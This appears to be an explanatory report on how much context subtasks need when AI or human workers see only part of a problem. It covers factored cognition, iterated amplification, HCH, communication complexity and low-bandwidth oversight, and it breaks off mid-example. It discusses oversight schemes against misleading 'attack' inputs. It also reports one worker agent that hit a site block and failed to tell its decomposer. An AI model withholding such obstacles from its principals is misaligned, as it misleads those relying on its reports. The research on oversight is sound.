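# How Much Context a Subtask Must Carry When Workers Cannot See the Whole Problem

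## Dividing a problem among workers who see only their piece

Task decomposition means splitting a problem into parts that different people or programs can work on separately. Companies and laboratories do it, as do AI systems that hand parts of a long task to copies of themselves. Whoever splits the problem has to decide how much information about the whole to pass on with each part. If each part needs only a few facts, the parts can be split further, until a large problem becomes many small ones. If every part needs nearly all the information, splitting achieves little, because each worker must first read almost everything that one person working alone would have read.

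In an experiment with film reviews, Ought (2020), a research group that tested this kind of division on people, came across the claim that a film features a group of high-school activists. The review is about 5,000 characters long, roughly a page, so workers who may each read no more than 400 characters would have to check the claim against excerpts. The reviewer calls the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Both phrases fit easily into 400 characters and make the claim look true, but it is false. The reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties. The evidence for that is scattered through the text, such as a remark that one of the group is a college graduate, and it is hard to find one short quotation that establishes it.

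The *decomposer* is the person or model that splits the problem and writes the subtasks. A *worker* is a person or model that does one subtask and sees only what the decomposer sends or what it can look up for itself. The *brief* is everything the decomposer sends, including instructions, background and data, and the *report* is what the worker sends back. A *context budget* is the most a worker may read, or the longest it may work, on one subtask. In its early experiments, Ought mostly gave people 90 seconds per subtask, but it came to prefer a cap of around 400 characters in and out because the time limit made people frantic and the problems harder than necessary.

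### Context share and overhead ratio

Two quantities describe how well a problem divides. The *context share* of a subtask is the fraction of the whole problem that a worker must read to do that subtask well. The *overhead ratio* is the workers' total effort, measured in time or in text read, divided by the effort of one worker who sees the whole problem.

With a 5,000-character review and a budget of 400, a worker can do a subtask properly only if its context share is 0.08 or less. Finding the director's name probably qualifies. Judging whether the praise is ironic probably does not. The overhead ratio is a separate matter, as three ways of dividing the same review show, counting only the text of the review that each worker reads:

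| Division of the review | Workers | Characters each must read | Context share | Overhead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each worker searches one slice for mentions of anyone's age | 13 | about 385 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Each worker answers one narrow question about a short passage, and the passages overlap | 100 | 400 | 0.08 | 8 |
| Each worker judges one quality of the whole review, such as its tone | 3 | 5,000 | 1 | 3 |

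Measured this way, the overhead ratio is the number of workers multiplied by their average context share, plus whatever the instructions and reports add. The hundred narrow questions have a higher overhead ratio than the three broad ones, yet only the narrow ones fit the budget. A high overhead ratio is manageable with enough workers, but adding workers does not help when a subtask's context share is too high for any one of them. The only remedy then is to split the subtask again, which helps only if the new pieces each need less context than the old one did.

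Some problems divide into pieces that can be solved independently. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026), a study of web search by language models, used requests such as finding the release years of five books, where each lookup needs only one title. At the other extreme, a worker looking for a contradiction in a contract may need to see every clause.

Two published results come close to measuring the overhead ratio. Ought found that reading-comprehension questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when people answered them in pieces, a ratio of roughly 12 or more. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that teams of language models needed more work than a single model, from 58 percent more when the models worked independently to 515 percent more in the most heavily coordinated design. Those are overhead ratios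 of about 1.6 and 6.2. Neither result shows how much of the problem each worker had to read, because a team can reach a high ratio either by asking many tiny questions or by sending everyone the whole file.

### Three places where information goes missing

A decomposer and a worker, whether people or models, can pass only limited information to each other. This is an information bottleneck in the ordinary sense, not the machine-learning method of that name.

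The most obvious loss is a *hand-off loss*, a failure that occurs because the decomposer knew something a worker needed and did not pass it on. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models build AI agents for businesses. In one set-up, a coding model saw only the written instructions of the model above it. The exact names of the input and output fields were lost in the hand-off in about 10 percent of builds. Including them would have barely lengthened the instructions.

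Some briefs are bad for reasons other than hand-off loss. The decomposer may also lack the missing fact, particularly if it too works under a context budget and has never read the whole problem. It may also add something false. In one case that Stojanovska and colleagues describe, the decomposer needed the release year of the book *The Calamity Club*, guessed that the title belonged to a film, and wrote the guess into the brief. The worker did not have the original request to check the guess against.

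Adding context to a thin brief can cause another kind of loss, because the worker may be unable to absorb it all within its budget. Someone with 90 seconds and three pages of background will skim or give up. A language model can take in text up to a fixed limit, but its accuracy can decline well before that limit as the text grows. A decomposer that is unsure what matters therefore has no safe default, since a short brief may leave out something essential and a full one can make the worker miss it.

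Information can also be lost when workers report back. Stojanovska and colleagues describe a worker assigned to fetch economic growth figures from the World Bank's website. The site's rules for automated visitors blocked it, but the worker did not report this, and the decomposer kept sending similar requests that met the same obstacle. Short reports are often deliberate. In *Hermes* (2026), a system for reasoning with language models, the lowest-level workers never see the original problem and return only a compact report, which limits how much the decomposer has to read. However, a worker must then judge what is worth reporting without knowing what the report is for.

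### Factored cognition, iterated amplification and HCH

*Factored cognition* means solving a thinking task by splitting it, repeatedly if needed, into self-contained pieces that workers can do with little context. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to find something out, and you can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy has its own 15 minutes, but you get the answers immediately. The copies can add 25 hours of work, and if each of them also has 100 assistants, the second layer can add another 2,500. No worker spends more than 15 minutes on anything, so it is an open question what remains out of reach however many layers there are. A subject that takes a month to learn is an obvious candidate.

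Iterated amplification uses this division of work to train a model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* for tasks too large for any person to perform or judge alone, such as designing a transit system. A person receives a question and writes subquestions one at a time, each of which a copy of the current model answers. After a fixed number of rounds, the person combines the answers into a reply to the original question, and the model trains to imitate such replies. At first the model answers at random, so the person is in effect working alone and the model learns to answer only easy questions. Its answers to those then help the person with slightly harder questions, the model learns to answer these too, and the cycle repeats. A second model learns to imitate the person's choice of subquestions so that the person does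 not have to write all of them.

The experiments in the paper used toy problems, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. One problem starts from a permutation of 64 elements, a rule that sends each element to some element of the same set, and asks where a given element ends up after many applications of the rule. The algorithm finds the result of 2*k* steps by finding the result of *k* steps, then of *k* more from there. The smallest subquestion is where the rule sends one element, which requires one entry out of 64, a context share of about 0.016. Across the five toy problems, the method needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. But a permutation is almost an ideal case, and Christiano and colleagues wrote that their results provide no evidence about whether people can split interesting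 real tasks. They only hoped that a person could divide a question about a hundred-page design document into "pieces that depend on smaller and smaller parts of the context" until isolated facts were enough.

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised version of the same process without the training. Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2018 paper, devised it. A person answers a question with the help of a machine, which answers exactly as that person would with the same machine to consult. The person is therefore consulting a copy of themselves, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Since HCH does not depend on how well a model learns, it shows what dividing a problem can achieve on its own. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, an essay on Christiano's approach, uses HCH as a bound on what iterated amplification could accomplish with a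 human in charge.

A language model can now fill every position in such a tree. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies a model that calls itself on a subtask in a fresh context and gets back only the answer. It also describes a variant for constructions in which every call needs to see the original problem. In that variant, the program places the full text of the problem in front of each subtask, so a subtask one line long can have a context share close to 1. The tree of calls and short answers looks the same in both versions, so a neat decomposition is poor evidence that its pieces are small.

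### Why proponents want small pieces

Dividing a problem this way is appealing partly because it makes each call to a language model shorter and cheaper, since the search results for one book stay out of the context for the next. The alignment researchers who took up factored cognition had other reasons, related to supervision.

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts training a system on its results with training it on its procedure. Results are hard to get for a thirty-year forecast or a new public policy, and a system trained to score well on some measure of results may learn to game it. Training on procedure instead involves breaking the long task into short ones that make sense by themselves. In Ought's example of deciding whether to take iron supplements, one subtask of the literature review is to check whether a given study is a randomised controlled trial. A person can state that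 subtask precisely, show how to do it and tell whether someone else did it correctly, without waiting for any health outcomes.

Small pieces also make usable training data. According to Ought, the only concrete way to train a model to deliberate is to record people deliberating through explicit actions in narrow contexts. If a worker relies on an hour of background reading that isn't in the record, the model is trained on the conclusion without the grounds for it.

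A misleading enough text might turn one worker against the system's purpose, and that worker could pass the text on to others. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* reports Christiano's proposal to limit each worker to a range of possible inputs small enough for designers to verify in advance that none of them has this effect.

The same reasoning applies to *factored evaluation*, which divides up the work of checking an answer rather than finding one. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) says the group moved to factored evaluation partly because finding answers to any question of interesting complexity took an extremely large number of small steps. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a finished Sudoku, and good answers that already exist don't need to be rebuilt from scratch.

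All of these benefits depend on a low context share. If a supervisor has to read the whole review to tell whether a worker judged one sentence correctly, checking that piece is about as hard as checking the whole answer. Divided systems also compete with undivided ones. Ought conceded that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole on results had replaced more structured ones and worked much better.

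Proponents of iterated amplification worry much less about a high overhead ratio. Christiano and colleagues accept that solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be far less efficient than considering the problem as a whole. Their method only needs a person working with copies of the model to do somewhat better than one copy alone, because the model can learn from even a small improvement. The finished model answers directly instead of working through the tree of subtasks, so most of the overhead falls in training. Developers who run the whole tree for every request incur the overhead each time.

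## Theory: when a piece needs little of the problem and when it needs nearly all

The overhead depends mostly on how much context the pieces share. A toy model, made for this report and not drawn from any study, illustrates how fast the overhead can grow.

A decomposer cuts a problem of *n* characters into *b* equal slices. No slice makes sense alone, so each piece also carries a copy of shared context, such as the question and whatever the earlier passages established. Suppose this context is always a fraction *a* of the text the decomposer splits. Each piece then has *n*(1/*b* + *a*) characters. If that exceeds the workers' context budget, further decomposers split the pieces the same way. After *k* levels there are *b*ᵏ pieces of *n*(1/*b* + *a*)ᵏ characters, so the workers at the bottom read *n*(1 + *ab*)ᵏ characters in total.

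The pieces get shorter only if *a* is below 1 − 1/*b*, which is 0.8 for a five-way split. Take the 5,000-character film review again, with a budget of 400 characters and five pieces at every split:

| Shared context (*a*) | Length of a piece after one split | Levels until a piece fits | Pieces at that level | Total reading, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,500 | 3 | 125 | about 3.4 times |
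| 0.2 | 2,000 | 3 | 125 | 8 times |
| 0.5 | 3,500 | 8 | 390,625 | about 22,500 times |
| 0.8 | 5,000 | never | – | – |

Raising *a* from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the shared context five times as large but the reading more than 6,000 times as large, because each level copies the context again, including the copies made at earlier levels. Splitting into more pieces doesn't solve this. With *a* at 0.5, a ten-way split gets the pieces under 400 characters in 5 levels and reduces the reading, but only to 7,776 times the original. A twenty-way split also takes 5 levels but raises the reading to about 161,000 times the original, since every extra piece needs its own copy of the context.

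A constant fraction is a pessimistic assumption. It fits a problem in which understanding half of the text takes half as much background as understanding all of it. Often the shared context is more like a set of instructions, which stay the same length however small the slice. If they take up *s* characters, a piece of length *x* divides into pieces of length *x*/*b* + *s*, and repeated splitting brings the length toward *sb*/(*b* − 1) but never below it. With *s* = 100, pieces of the review fit after 2 levels, and the workers read 1.6 times the original. With *s* = 300, the lengths run 1,300, 560, 412 and 382, so the pieces fit after 4 levels, and the workers read about 48 times the original. With *s* = 350, only about eight words more, the pieces never fit, because the lengths level off at 437.5.

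The model favors decomposition by assuming that the decomposer at the top reads all 5,000 characters, which no worker may do, and then picks exactly the right context to share. It also takes *a* and *s* as given, though the interesting question is what makes them large or small.

### Small steps and a large input

A clever enough decomposer can always divide a computation into pieces that share few working notes. Yang and colleagues, in the paper on models that call themselves in fresh contexts, proved that any problem a computer can solve in *T* steps divides into calls that each hold the input plus working notes whose length grows only with the logarithm of *T*. For a million steps, the notes are a small multiple of 20 bits long.

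One way to see this is to ask about the computer's memory one cell at a time. The contents of cell 12 after step 500 depend on the contents of cells 11, 12 and 13 after step 499. A call asking about cell 12 can make three calls of the same form, and so on back to the start. Each call needs little more than a cell number and a step number, and even very large numbers take few digits to write.

The theorem is weaker than it seems, because recursion shrinks only the notes and not the input. Yang and colleagues point out that a call's context cannot be shorter than the part of the input it has to read. For a task such as finding one sentence in a long document, splitting the reasoning doesn't help until the worker has some way to get to the right passage. The number of calls can also grow exponentially. If every question leads to three more, tracing a computation back thirty steps takes about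 309 trillion calls, although only 961 of the questions are different. Storing the answers would remove the repetition, but the basic version of the recursive model does not store them.

Anyone who wants small pieces for the sake of supervision faces another difficulty, because the theorem starts from a program that already solves the problem. A language model that can tell whether a reviewer's praise is ironic is such a program, and the theorem would divide its work into arithmetic steps, any one of which a person could check without learning anything about irony.

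### The least that two people must tell each other

If no worker may hold the whole input, the workers must exchange messages to make up for it. Communication complexity, which Andrew Yao introduced in 1979, is the study of how short those messages can be. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (Roughgarden, 2015) describes the standard version. Alice holds one part of the input, Bob holds the other, and neither can see the other's part. They agree on a procedure in advance and cooperate fully. The communication complexity of a problem is the number of bits they exchange in the worst case when they use the procedure that minimizes that number.

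Alice and Bob can compute without limit, so a lower bound on the bits they must exchange holds however capable the workers are. If a problem split in two has a communication complexity of 10,000 bits and nobody sees both halves, the workers must exchange at least 10,000 bits, directly or through a decomposer.

Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a long file and want to know whether the two files are identical. If they must never be wrong, they need at least as many bits as the file contains, and Alice may as well send the whole thing. If they can accept a small chance of error, a handful of bits is enough:

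1. Alice and Bob both look at the same list of random bits, which is as long as the file.
2. Alice picks out the bits of her file at the positions where the random list has a 1. She counts the ones among them and tells Bob whether the count is odd or even.
3. Bob does the same with his own file and compares the results.

Identical files always give the same result. If the files differ at some position, including that position changes the result for only one of them. A random bit decides whether to include it, so the two results disagree with a probability of exactly one half. Two random lists leave a 25 percent chance of missing the difference, and twenty leave less than one in a million, however long the files are. Without a shared random list, the message must be longer, but only about the logarithm of the file's length.

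The next problem sounds no harder but requires far more communication. Alice and Bob each hold a set of items from a common list of *n*, and they want to know whether any item is in both sets. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger proved in 1992 that the amount they communicate must grow in proportion to *n*, even if they are allowed to be wrong a third of the time. Razborov found a simpler proof the same year. Roughgarden writes that if you remember only one result from the field, it should be this one. A short fingerprint does not work here, because two sets that share a single item can look almost exactly like two sets that share none.

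Looking for a contradiction in a contract is a problem of this kind. One worker could list everything the first half permits and another everything the second half forbids, and any item on both lists would be a contradiction. In the worst case, the workers must exchange about as much as the lists contain, so giving one of them the whole contract would be simpler.

But the worst case requires long lists. Håstad and Wigderson showed that if each set has only *k* items, an exchange of around *k* bits is enough, however many items the sets could have been drawn from. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes the method. Alice and Bob share a long list of random subsets. Alice finds the first subset that contains all of her items and sends Bob its position in the list, which takes about *k* bits. Bob can then discard each of his items that is not in that subset, which is about half of them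 if he has nothing in common with Alice. They take turns, and each message is shorter than the one before. For the contract, the amount of communication therefore depends on how many permissions and prohibitions it contains, and hardly at all on how many it could have contained.

### Sending a brief or answering a question

The amount of communication needed also depends on who may send messages. Suppose Alice holds a text of *n* bits and Bob needs one of them, but Alice does not know which. If only Alice may send a message, its length must grow in proportion to *n*, even if Bob may sometimes get the answer wrong. If Bob can ask, he sends the position and Alice sends back that bit. For the film review, which is 40,000 bits at eight bits a character, this takes 17 bits in total.

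In the one-way version, Alice is like a decomposer who must write a brief before knowing what the worker will need. That brief may have to be nearly as long as the source, even though the worker will use almost none of it. A worker that can look things up or ask questions doesn't need the long brief, provided it knows what to ask for. The subtask's context share is tiny in both versions, but they differ in whether anyone can identify the relevant part before sending the message.

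Asking several questions in turn can save even more, as one of Roughgarden's examples shows. Alice and Bob both know who is friends with whom in a club of 1,000 people. Alice has a group of people who are all friends with one another, and Bob has a group in which no two people are friends. The groups can share at most one person, and Alice and Bob want to know whether they do. Alice names someone in her group who is friends with fewer than half of the club. If that person is not in Bob's group, they can both rule out everyone except that person's friends, which leaves fewer than half of the people. If Alice has nobody to name, Bob names someone in his group who is friends with at least half, and they rule out all of those friends. If neither has anyone to name, the groups have no one in common.

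The two parties can find the answer in about ten rounds, using at most about 200 bits. A single message from Alice would need bits in proportion to the size of the club. This is a special case of the problem about overlapping sets, and it takes few bits because both parties know the network of friendships and can respond to each other's answers.

These bounds all describe the hardest inputs, and ordinary documents may be much easier. The theory still gives a way to rank tasks without running any system on them. *Silo-Bench* (2026), a test environment for teams of language models that each hold part of the data, sorts its tasks into three levels by the minimum communication they require.

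### Language models as the workers

Language models lack the unlimited computing power of Alice and Bob. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) replaces Alice and Bob with transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. In its model, *w* workers divide an input of *N* symbols into equal, non-overlapping chunks, and one worker acts as a manager that gives the final answer. At each time step, a worker can write one symbol of its own reasoning, send one symbol to another worker or all of them, or receive one.

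The transformers are idealised, and each attention head, a component that looks back over the text, picks out a single position. Such a worker can find a matching entry anywhere in its chunk in one step, but it has to write out intermediate results to count or keep track of something.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measure three quantities. Size is the total number of steps that all the workers take. Depth is the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another, so it approximates elapsed time. Communication is the number of messages sent. None of the three includes reading the chunk, so size corresponds to the effort in the overhead ratio only if effort means reasoning and messages.

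Dividing a task among workers cannot reduce the total computation by more than a constant factor, and for some tasks it increases the total. The proof shows that a single worker can imitate the members of any team one after another, writing down whose turn it is and then what that member would have written. This takes roughly two symbols for each one the team writes. The single worker needs a context large enough for everything, so splitting can still be the only option when the context budget is tight. Splitting can also save time.

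Saving time requires messages. If a task needs only a fixed number of messages however many workers share it, then a single worker could already have solved it in a fixed number of steps, and there was no time to save. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues worked out the costs for three kinds of task, here up to constant factors:

| Task | Total steps (size) | Longest chain of steps (depth) | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
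| Recall: find the value that belongs to a given key | *w* | constant | constant |
| State tracking: follow something through a series of changes | *N* | at most *N*/*w* + log *w* | *w* |
| *k*-hop reasoning: look up *k* facts, each of which depends on the last | at most *wk* | at most *k* | *k* |

In a recall task, workers look up the value paired with a given key, here 7. Suppose the first of three workers holds the pairs 4:C and 8:A, the second holds 6:E and 1:H, and the third holds 7:D and 2:X. Each worker checks its own pairs, and only the third finds a match and reports D. A larger table only requires more workers. With *w* workers, each subtask carries 1/*w* of the context, and no worker needs to know what the others hold.

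**State tracking.** The simplest case is parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Four workers can divide 11100100 into 11, 10, 01 and 00. They find the parities 0, 1, 1 and 0, combine these in pairs to get 1 and 1, and combine those to get 0, so the number of ones is even. With 1,024 bits and 32 workers, each worker goes through 32 bits and five rounds of combining follow, so the work takes about 37 sequential steps instead of 1,024.

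Every worker has to report, because a single bit anywhere can change the answer, but each report is only one bit long, however long the chunk. In any task of this type, the report doesn't grow with the chunk, because a chunk can have only a fixed number of possible effects. In a harder version that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested, five balls change places among five bins, and a worker can summarize any number of swaps by reporting where each ball ends up. The possible effects of a chapter of a novel have no such limit, and a report that is enough to answer every later question could be as long as the chapter.

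**Multi-hop reasoning.** Suppose the question is who supervises John's boss. One worker has the fact that John's boss is Mary, and another has the fact that Mary's supervisor is Tom. The manager asks all the workers for John's boss and has to wait for the answer before it can ask for Mary's supervisor, so adding workers does not shorten the chain. It does add work, because every worker searches its facts at every hop. If 500 facts are split evenly among 25 workers, a 20-hop question takes 500 searches, of which 20 find a fact. One worker with all the facts would need 20 searches.

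The brief for each hop is still short. A worker looking for Mary's supervisor does not need to know that the question began with John, because the name "Mary" is all it needs from the previous hop. Not every task allows such short briefs. If the question were whether Mary had treated John fairly, the worker would need more than one name.

Dividing the input works better than adding workers who each read all of it. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues considered a system in which every worker reads the whole input, writes only a short piece of reasoning and then votes. If the length of the reasoning can grow only logarithmically with the length of the input, the system needs a nearly exponential number of workers to compute parity correctly every time. Dividing the string takes no more workers than there are bits, with about the same amount of time for each.

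### Tests of the predictions

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues then tested these procedures on real models, mainly the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. They hard-coded what each model sent and to which others, so the models only had to work on their pieces of the problem.

The recall test used a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco, hidden in a collection of essays of up to 100,000 words. Each worker ran on the smaller model, read 2,000 words (2 percent of the document at its longest), and passed on what it found. This divided system was compared with a vote among eight copies of the model that each read everything. The divided system found the sentence in all ten runs for 119 of the 121 combinations of document length and sentence position, while the vote did so for 107.

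On parity problems with strings of 16 to 512 bits, combining results in a tree was more accurate than voting or sending all the results to one manager, and its advantage grew with string length. Adding workers shortened the chain of steps, as the theory predicts, until the number of messages became very large. The chain then grew slightly longer because the models kept repeating the question and explaining the procedure. This repeated text acts like the fixed term *s* in the toy model, because each worker adds the same amount no matter how little data it has.

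The bounds assume that every worker is right, but an error anywhere in a parity tree flips the final answer unless another error cancels it. If each of the tree's *M* calls is wrong with probability ε, the final answer is wrong with probability (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᴹ)/2. Combining 512 bits in pairs takes 511 calls, so an error rate of one in a thousand calls makes the final answer wrong 32 percent of the time. Combining eight results at a time takes only 73 calls and reduces this to 7 percent, if the longer pieces are no more error-prone than the shorter ones. This is a reason to make pieces larger than the context budget requires.

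On multi-hop questions, asking one hop at a time generally did better than a vote among models that saw all the facts. The difference increased with the number of hops and was clearer with 500 facts than with 100. On questions of only four hops, the vote sometimes did better. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues think the risk of an error in one of the rounds outweighed the difficulty of searching a longer list in those cases.

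### Workers who already know the task

In all of these results, the workers lack only data. Alice and Bob know which question they are answering and agree on a procedure before they see their inputs. The idealised transformers have the procedure built in. The theory measures how much data passes between workers, but not how much explanation of the task they would need.

The real models needed a long explanation even for a task as simple as looking up someone's boss. The published instructions for a worker in the multi-hop test run to about 300 words. They explain what a fact looks like, what to reply if the fact is missing, and why not to guess from similar facts, and they include three worked examples. The 20 facts the worker had to search come to about 100 words, so about three quarters of the input was the same for every worker. By the toy model's arithmetic, giving each worker fewer facts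 would have saved very little.

For the film review, the explanation is the harder part. A worker deciding whether an excerpt supports the claim about high-school activists needs to know that "kids" may be an insult, that a person's age may appear only indirectly, and that the decomposer wants passing mentions of college reported. These points concern what counts as relevant, not data that another worker holds, and the decomposer may not realise they need stating until a worker gets one wrong. No theorem described here sets a minimum length for such an explanation or shows that it gets shorter as the piece gets smaller.

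*Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a setup closer to that of a decomposer and a worker. A main agent with the broader context sends a message of limited length to an executor that has only a local view. On six sets of practical tasks, including software repair and customer service, communication helped when the local view lacked useful context. When the executor could already see most of what it needed, the effect varied with how it received its information.

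### What a model learns when it sees only the piece

Missing context has been harmful in the cases so far, but it can also protect a model that learns from its subtasks. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained the same small transformer in two ways on the same worked calculations, such as add(square(double(2)), 1), where only the last digit of each result counts. One version read the full record of each calculation, as a language model does when it reasons in one long text. The other saw only the piece it was working on, plus the answers to any calls it had made. This isolated version would see square(4) as a separate problem, without the 2 that the 4 came from or the 1 still to be added.

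On new examples of the same kind as the training examples, isolation makes little difference. A transformer with the full record can identify the part that belongs to the current piece and ignore the rest, and Yang and colleagues proved that a rule which does this is longer than the isolated rule by at most a constant factor. By a standard result, a learner that chooses the shortest rule consistent with its *m* training examples has an error of at most about 0.69 times the rule's length in bits, divided by *m*, plus a small allowance for an unlucky sample. Lengthening the rule by a constant factor therefore weakens the guarantee by at most about the same factor. In the experiment, the isolated version learned from fewer examples at first, but the version with the full record caught up.

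The two versions differed in accuracy on calculations longer than any in the training data, where the longest record was 595 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text). On records up to a quarter longer than that, the isolated version was right 99.3 percent of the time and the full-record version 79 percent. On records two to two and a half times as long, the isolated version was right 98.6 percent of the time and the full-record version 10.6 percent, about as often as if it had guessed among the ten possible digits.

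Yang and colleagues' explanation is that the full record offers shortcuts. They tested this by planting shortcuts in the training examples. In one set, a value deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer, so copying it worked as well as calculating. Both versions scored 100 percent on these examples. When the value and the answer no longer matched, the isolated version, which never had access to the value, still got 87.3 percent right. The full-record version got 7 percent right and gave the planted value 92.7 percent of the time. With six different shortcuts, the full-record version's accuracy ranged from 0.3 to 14.7 percent, against 86 to 99.7 percent for the isolated version.

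*How Recursive Language Models Generalize* proves that a learner with the full record will sometimes depend on context that a piece does not carry. Suppose the learner has found a rule that fits its training data and is shorter than any rule that would work on isolated pieces. Then it answers at least one piece in that data correctly in place but incorrectly when the piece stands alone. A learner that sees only isolated pieces cannot fail in this way, because it gives the same answer to the same piece in any larger problem. A supervisor who checks small pieces therefore does not need to recheck a piece in every new setting once it has passed. The paper's abstract suggests that reliable AI agents may need this sort of restriction on what they can see.

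The protection covers only pieces that the learner saw in training. On records more than five times as long as the training records, the isolated version's accuracy fell to 76.4 percent because some of the pieces were also longer than any it had seen. The argument also assumes that the right answer to a piece depends only on the text of that piece. This is true by definition for square(4), but not for the phrase "rich kids angry at their parents", because the rest of the review is evidence about what the phrase means. A model trained on the phrase alone would learn to give the same wrong answer every time.

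## The dispute over how small a piece of thinking can be

Whether the phrase "rich kids angry at their parents" is too small a piece depends on how much else a worker is allowed to read. Supporters of iterated amplification had two very different amounts in mind, which William Saunders distinguished in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. He had at first pictured the larger amount and later concluded that Paul Christiano meant the smaller.

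Under *high-bandwidth oversight*, each worker is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day, reads as much of the input as time allows, and takes requests in ordinary language. Fifteen minutes is enough to read the 5,000-character film review about four times. Under *low-bandwidth oversight*, a worker may only see inputs from a fixed, finite set. This restriction applies to both the original question and the answers that other workers send back.

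### Fifteen minutes or ten words

Saunders took the size of that set from Christiano's essay *Universality and security amplification*, reading it as a guess that 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and 10³⁰ probably unsafe. These are large numbers of inputs, but each input is tiny:

| Measure of one input | Set of 10⁸ inputs | Set of 10³⁰ inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | about 27 | about 100 |
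| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |

Typical English needs fewer bits per word than arbitrary words do, because a reader can guess much of it in advance. Even so, the ten-word figure is generous, since it allows less than three bits per word.

Ought's limit of 400 characters, or roughly 70 words, is above even the size that Christiano thought unsafe, so experiments under that limit test high-bandwidth oversight. Saunders argues that they are still relevant to low-bandwidth oversight, because if people can't divide a problem into 15-minute pieces, they can't divide it into ten-word pieces either. If they can divide it into 15-minute pieces, they might be able to divide those pieces further.

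The limit is so tight because of concern that a misleading text, which Christiano calls an attack, could turn a worker against the system. Adding workers doesn't protect against this, because if a person would fall for an argument, ten copies of that person would too. But if even the simplest attack is more complicated than any piece a worker sees, no worker can encounter one.

This requires a measure of how complicated a query is. Christiano imagines a person making up queries at random by a mixture of methods. The complexity of a query is −log₂ of the probability that this process produces it, so a query that turns up once in 10⁸ tries has a complexity of about 27 bits. The measure reflects how surprising a query is, so a long but familiar question can count as simpler than a short string of random letters. The figure of 10⁸ comes from Christiano, who felt "pretty safe" assuming that this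 many random queries would not include an attack. Saunders's conversion to a set of inputs is only a slight simplification, because Christiano also describes a worker who can respond only to the billion most common queries, which is about 30 bits.

People could search the lower number of queries for attacks by hand. Someone who writes a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce 2 million. Christiano suspects that people with some skill at choosing queries would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as chance would. A year of the ten people's work would then equal 20 million to 2 billion random queries. Even at the higher rate, covering 10³⁰ queries would take them 5 × 10²⁰ years.

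Splitting a question does not always make it simpler, and Christiano's condition for when it does limits what the brief can reveal about the parent question. The subquestion of when some event happened could come from asking whether the event helped cause the Great Depression, whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu, or many other questions. Each possible origin makes the subquestion more likely to turn up at random and so less complex. If every question splits into 16 subquestions, a subquestion is sure to be simpler than its parent as long as no reader could guess the parent from it with a probability above 1 in 32, which means that each brief must leave out at least five bits about its origin. This conflicts with the worker's needs, because a brief that explains what the work is for helps the worker but also lets the worker guess the parent question. Christiano doubts that complexity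 should be defined by how likely a question is to turn up at random, but the conflict would probably remain under a better definition.

### Workers as lookup tables

Saunders points out that a lookup table could replace a worker who can receive only finitely many inputs. Someone could show the worker every possible input once, write down each response, and use the table from then on. Anyone who doubts that a large collection of lookup tables could do a task should therefore doubt that low-bandwidth workers could do it.

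Filling in the table for 10⁸ inputs, at 30 seconds each, would take one person about 400 working years. That is a lot of work but not absurd, whereas no one could fill in a table with 10³⁰ entries.

Christiano accepts this apparent refutation and treats the table as a goal. If enough copies of the restricted worker could solve problems of any difficulty, the table would be a small "core" for reasoning, and consulting it often enough would produce behaviour as sophisticated as anyone wanted. Nothing in the theory of computation rules this out. A computer processor also responds to a small set of instructions in fixed ways, and it can run any program. But somebody has to write the processor's program, whereas the table's ten-word entries would have to contain whatever it takes to work out a program for an unfamiliar problem. Christiano thinks that if amplification works well, there is about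 an even chance that it will use an explicit core that people understand rather than a messy one learned from humans.

Many people liked iterated amplification because an AI would learn to reason from humans, common sense included. Saunders concludes that with workers this restricted, people would first have to figure out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would learn from the explicit version. A critic replied that researchers would again have to solve every critical problem of reasoning before anyone builds the system, which the approach was supposed to avoid. Saunders partly agreed, but thought that a table is easier to repair than a formal theory, since its makers can add entries for misspelled questions, for instance, and a thousand sanity checks.

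### Passing on material unread

Ten words cannot hold a film review, so low-bandwidth workers need some way to handle text that they may not read. A *pointer* is a reference to material that a worker can open, or pass on unopened. In Christiano's design, every message is a mixture of text and pointers. A worker can open a pointer, start another worker, send a worker a message and see the reply, or finish by replying to whoever asked. With the claim about high-school activists, the process might go like this:

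1. The first worker receives the question "Does document A show that the activists are in high school?" and does not open document A.
2. It asks a second worker to find the passages in A about anyone's age or education. The second worker has others search the document piece by piece, and returns a pointer to a list of passages.
3. The first worker asks a third whether anything in the list shows that the activists are adults. The third worker does not read the list. It sends the first item to a fourth worker and the rest of the list, with the same question, to a fifth.
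4. The fourth worker opens its item, reads that one of the group is a college graduate, and replies that this person is an adult.
5. The third worker passes this on, and the first replies that A contradicts the claim.

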